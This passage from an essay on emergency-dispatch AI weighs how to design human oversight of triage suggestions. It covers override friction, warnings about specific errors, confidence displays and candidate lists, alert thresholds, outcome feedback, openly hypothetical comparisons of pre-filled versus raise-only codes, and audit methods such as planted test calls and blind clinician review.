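The right to override a suggestion is a weak safeguard if overriding takes more effort or brings more blame than agreeing. The Catalan prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, and a second person must validate any change to its estimate. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend, but officials don't see that figure when they use the tool.

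The second-signature rule makes it easier for officials to agree with a rating than to override it, whether or not the rating is correct. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that the rule discourages overrides, since officials may agree with most of the ratings anyway. Copenhagen's requirement that operators justify ignoring a true alert also makes agreeing the easier choice.

An emergency centre can make accepting and changing a suggestion equally easy by requiring one click for each and asking for a reason after a random sample of both. Managers would lose a little control over careless overrides, but they could make up for this by checking whether overrides were right. They should not count overrides against an operator in themselves, because someone who makes many may be the only one who has noticed that the software struggles with a local accent.

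### Training, displayed uncertainty and explanations

General warnings about automation bias have a poor record, and training didn't stop wrong advice from lowering the Pakistani doctors' scores. More specific information may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments, set in a medical context, in which telling people about an AI's errors and biases made them adopt those biases less.

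The most useful warning tells an operator when to ask another question. The cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen model missed, for example, often involved a language barrier or a caller who said the patient was breathing normally. An operator who knows this can listen more carefully on those calls instead of distrusting every suggestion. Training operators to recognise such calls takes them off the phones, and the centre has to repeat the training whenever an update changes the software's weaknesses.

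An operator shouldn't rely on feeling sure when reviewing an AI suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues report that pathology experts were more confident with the AI than without it, and that the more confident they were in an AI-assisted answer, the more they had relied on the AI.

Software can also show how uncertain it is about each call, which in theory helps the operator decide when to look more closely. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which a displayed confidence score helped people judge when to trust an AI's housing estimates. But in the meals experiment, adding a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure made no significant difference. The confidence colours in the Swedish trial also made little difference to working dispatchers.

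A confidence percentage doesn't tell the operator what to do. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Facilitated Decision Support System for Emergency Call Takers*, Lee and Byon (2023) propose showing a list instead, for South Korea's police emergency number, 112. Their model follows a transcript of the call and sorts it into 58 categories. When its confidence is fairly high, it shows one or a few candidates. When the caller's words fit several categories, it shows more, which should prompt the operator to ask a question that distinguishes between them.

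The model sets the length of the list partly by dissonance, which measures how evenly the evidence supports competing answers. With two possible answers, dissonance is twice the smaller belief. Beliefs of 0.4 in a heart problem and 0.4 in a pulled muscle would give a dissonance of 0.8, while beliefs of 0.7 and 0.1 would give 0.2. (The beliefs need not add up to one, because the remainder represents uncertainty.) For the father with chest pain, high dissonance would put both conditions on the screen, and the operator might ask whether the pain gets worse when he moves his arm.

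The best version of the model, trained on 17,218 real reports, chose the right category 83% of the time. This tested only the model. No call-takers used the list, and Lee and Byon don't report how often it contained the right answer. A list that omits the real emergency could mislead an operator more than a single guess, because it looks complete. The software could also make no suggestion on ambiguous calls, an approach Gitau argues for in medical diagnosis. An operator would then judge the hardest calls without help, but also without a suggestion that might mislead her.

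Explanations have mixed results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people judged teaching situations, and wrong AI suggestions led both groups to make more errors, whether the AI showed only a label, written reasons or highlighted text. With only a label, tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases the AI got wrong, and lay people in about 76%. However, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting text. *First Impressions* also cites a diabetes study in which explanations combined with guided reflection made decisions more accurate.

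These results make sense if an explanation helps only when it makes an error quicker to spot. "Low risk, based on age, history and symptoms" gives the operator nothing to check. "Low risk, based on: 'pulled something'" takes a second to read and shows her that the suggestion isn't based on what the son has just said about his father's colour.

### Few false alarms

The usual remedy for alert fatigue is to raise the threshold for showing an alert, but the software then misses more cardiac arrests. In the earlier made-up example of 12,500 calls with 100 cardiac arrests, the software flagged 90 arrests and raised 248 false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold cut the false alarms to 62 and the flagged arrests to 80. More than half of all alerts would be correct, up from about a quarter, but the software would miss 20 arrests instead of 10.

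The change helps only if operators respond to true alerts considerably more often than before. If they had acted on 65% of true alerts and now acted on 80%, the number of arrests they acted on would rise from about 58 to 64. If they had already been acting on 75%, the number would fall from about 67 to 64. These figures leave out calls that produce no alert, where an operator may take its absence as reassurance. A centre therefore has to measure how operators respond at each threshold, because the proportion of false alarms isn't enough to choose one.

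### Feedback on outcomes

It is hard to see how operators could learn when to trust the software without finding out how their calls ended, and so which suggestions were right. This argument rests more on reasoning than on trials. Ordinary work rarely provides useful lessons, as was the case with the Copenhagen alerts.

Since operators learn so little from their own calls alone, a centre should pool them. A monthly session could go through ten calls in which the AI and the operator disagreed and the hospital record shows which was right. It should include calls where the operator wrongly overrode the AI, or staff will only learn to distrust it. This requires staff time, access to hospital data and privacy safeguards. Knowing the outcome also biases reviewers. If a patient turns out to have had a heart attack, a C looks careless even if nothing the caller said pointed to one. Reviewers can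 reduce this bias by hearing the outcome only after they have discussed what the operator should have done.

### Three arrangements for one chest-pain call

Suppose the son says that his father has chest pain and thinks he "pulled something" in the garden. The software suggests a C, a slower response. The operator has a doubt she can't quite put into words, and without the suggestion she would enter a B.

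If the field already contains the C, the operator has to act quickly on a vague doubt to change it, and if she does nothing, the slower ambulance is sent.

If the software waits for the operator's code, she enters B and then sees a message that the software would have chosen C because of the words "pulled something". She can keep B, ask another question or switch to C. Her first judgement stays on record whatever she does. She can still abandon that judgement, as many people did in the Spanish experiment.

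If the AI may raise a priority but never lower it, the operator enters a B and sees no suggestion. The software could act only if she had entered a C and it had rated the call as more urgent, so it can't delay this ambulance.

The table gives made-up results for 100 calls like this one. All have a suggested code of C, but 20 are urgent. The table assumes that a pre-filled code influences operators more than one they see afterwards, which is plausible, but no trial in a dispatch centre has measured it.

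| Arrangement | Urgent patients given a C (of 20) | Other patients given a B (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| C already filled in | 13 | 10 |
| C shown after the operator's own code | 10 | 18 |
| AI may only raise | 8 | 24 |

The pre-filled code produces the fewest errors, 23 compared with 28 and 32, but it also leaves the largest number of urgent patients waiting. The raise-only rule gives a fast response to five more of the urgent patients, but also to 14 more patients who don't need one. The raise-only rule is the better choice if missing one urgent patient is as bad as making three needless trips with lights and siren. For possible heart attacks, many centres would accept that trade-off, unless they had so few ambulances that the needless trips delayed other urgent patients.

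The table understates the over-triage because it covers only calls on which the AI suggests a C. On other calls, the rule would raise codes that operators had rightly set low. This can add many responses, as the Copenhagen estimate of 28 extra full responses for each additional cardiac arrest shows. Letting the operator decline a proposed increase would reduce the over-triage, but the result would again depend on her catch rate, this time for needless increases.

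A rule that lets the software only raise a call's priority also prevents it from correcting an over-cautious system. In the Finnish data on chest pain, such software could have raised only 115 calls and could not have prevented any of the 411 unnecessary urgent responses. A centre in that position might keep the rule for live calls and have clinicians examine the software's lower ratings later, when they have time, to revise its protocol.

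The rule could also make operators less careful. If they come to expect the software to correct any rating that is too low, they may ask fewer questions before entering a C, and the number of missed patients in the last row could rise from eight to ten or twelve.

### Checks while the system is in use

A catch rate measured before launch may not last, since the software changes, staff leave and people get used to the screen. A centre can keep measuring it with planted test cases. A trained colleague plays the caller, the software shows a suggestion the centre has prepared, and the operator doesn't know the call is a test. Some suggestions should be right, because otherwise an operator could pass by rejecting everything. The centre should never plant a wrong suggestion in a real call, and it should drop a test as soon as real callers begin to queue.

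A centre could estimate its catch rate with a manageable number of tests. Copenhagen had about 65 operators. If each took one test a month and half the tests contained a wrong suggestion, there would be 390 wrong suggestions a year, giving a margin of error of about five percentage points. A single month would have only 32 or 33, with a margin of about 17 points, so a bad month could easily be chance. The tests can't rank individual operators, because each would face only about six wrong suggestions a year. Using them for discipline would also bring back the penalties that discourage overrides.

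Planted calls test only the situations the centre thought of. To find situations it missed, clinicians should review real calls that ended with a slower response after the AI suggested one, without knowing what the AI or the operator chose. The reviews should start with calls where the operator entered a higher code and then lowered it, and calls from people who rang back within a day. Checking repeat callers would have picked out Pamela Hogan's call without any AI.

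A random sample is still necessary because some patients don't call back. If clinicians examined 300 such calls at random and found no urgent patient, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. In a city that transfers 7,400 callers a year, as Seattle did in 2024, that would be up to 74 people. Corti estimates that reviewing a call by hand takes 30 to 40 minutes, so the sample would take 150 to 200 hours. Clinicians would also need hospital records or a follow-up call to the patient, since a recording alone may sound harmless.

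Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as an outside auditor or a committee, should examine disagreements between people and the AI and make the final decision. In dispatch, this review can only happen after the ambulance has left, but it would still show whether the operators or the software tend to be right when they disagree, and for which callers.

The centre should also hide the suggestions on a small random share of calls. This gives the centre a current baseline of how operators judge calls without the AI, so it can see whether the AI's influence is growing. It also keeps operators in practice. Gitau warns that people who hand routine work to an AI may gradually lose the skill they need to check the AI's work.

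These checks protect people only if a bad result has consequences, which the centre should set in advance. For example, it might decide to stop pre-filling codes if the catch rate on planted calls stays below 50% for a year, and to stop the software from suggesting a C for chest pain if clinicians find more than a set number of urgent patients among the slower responses.
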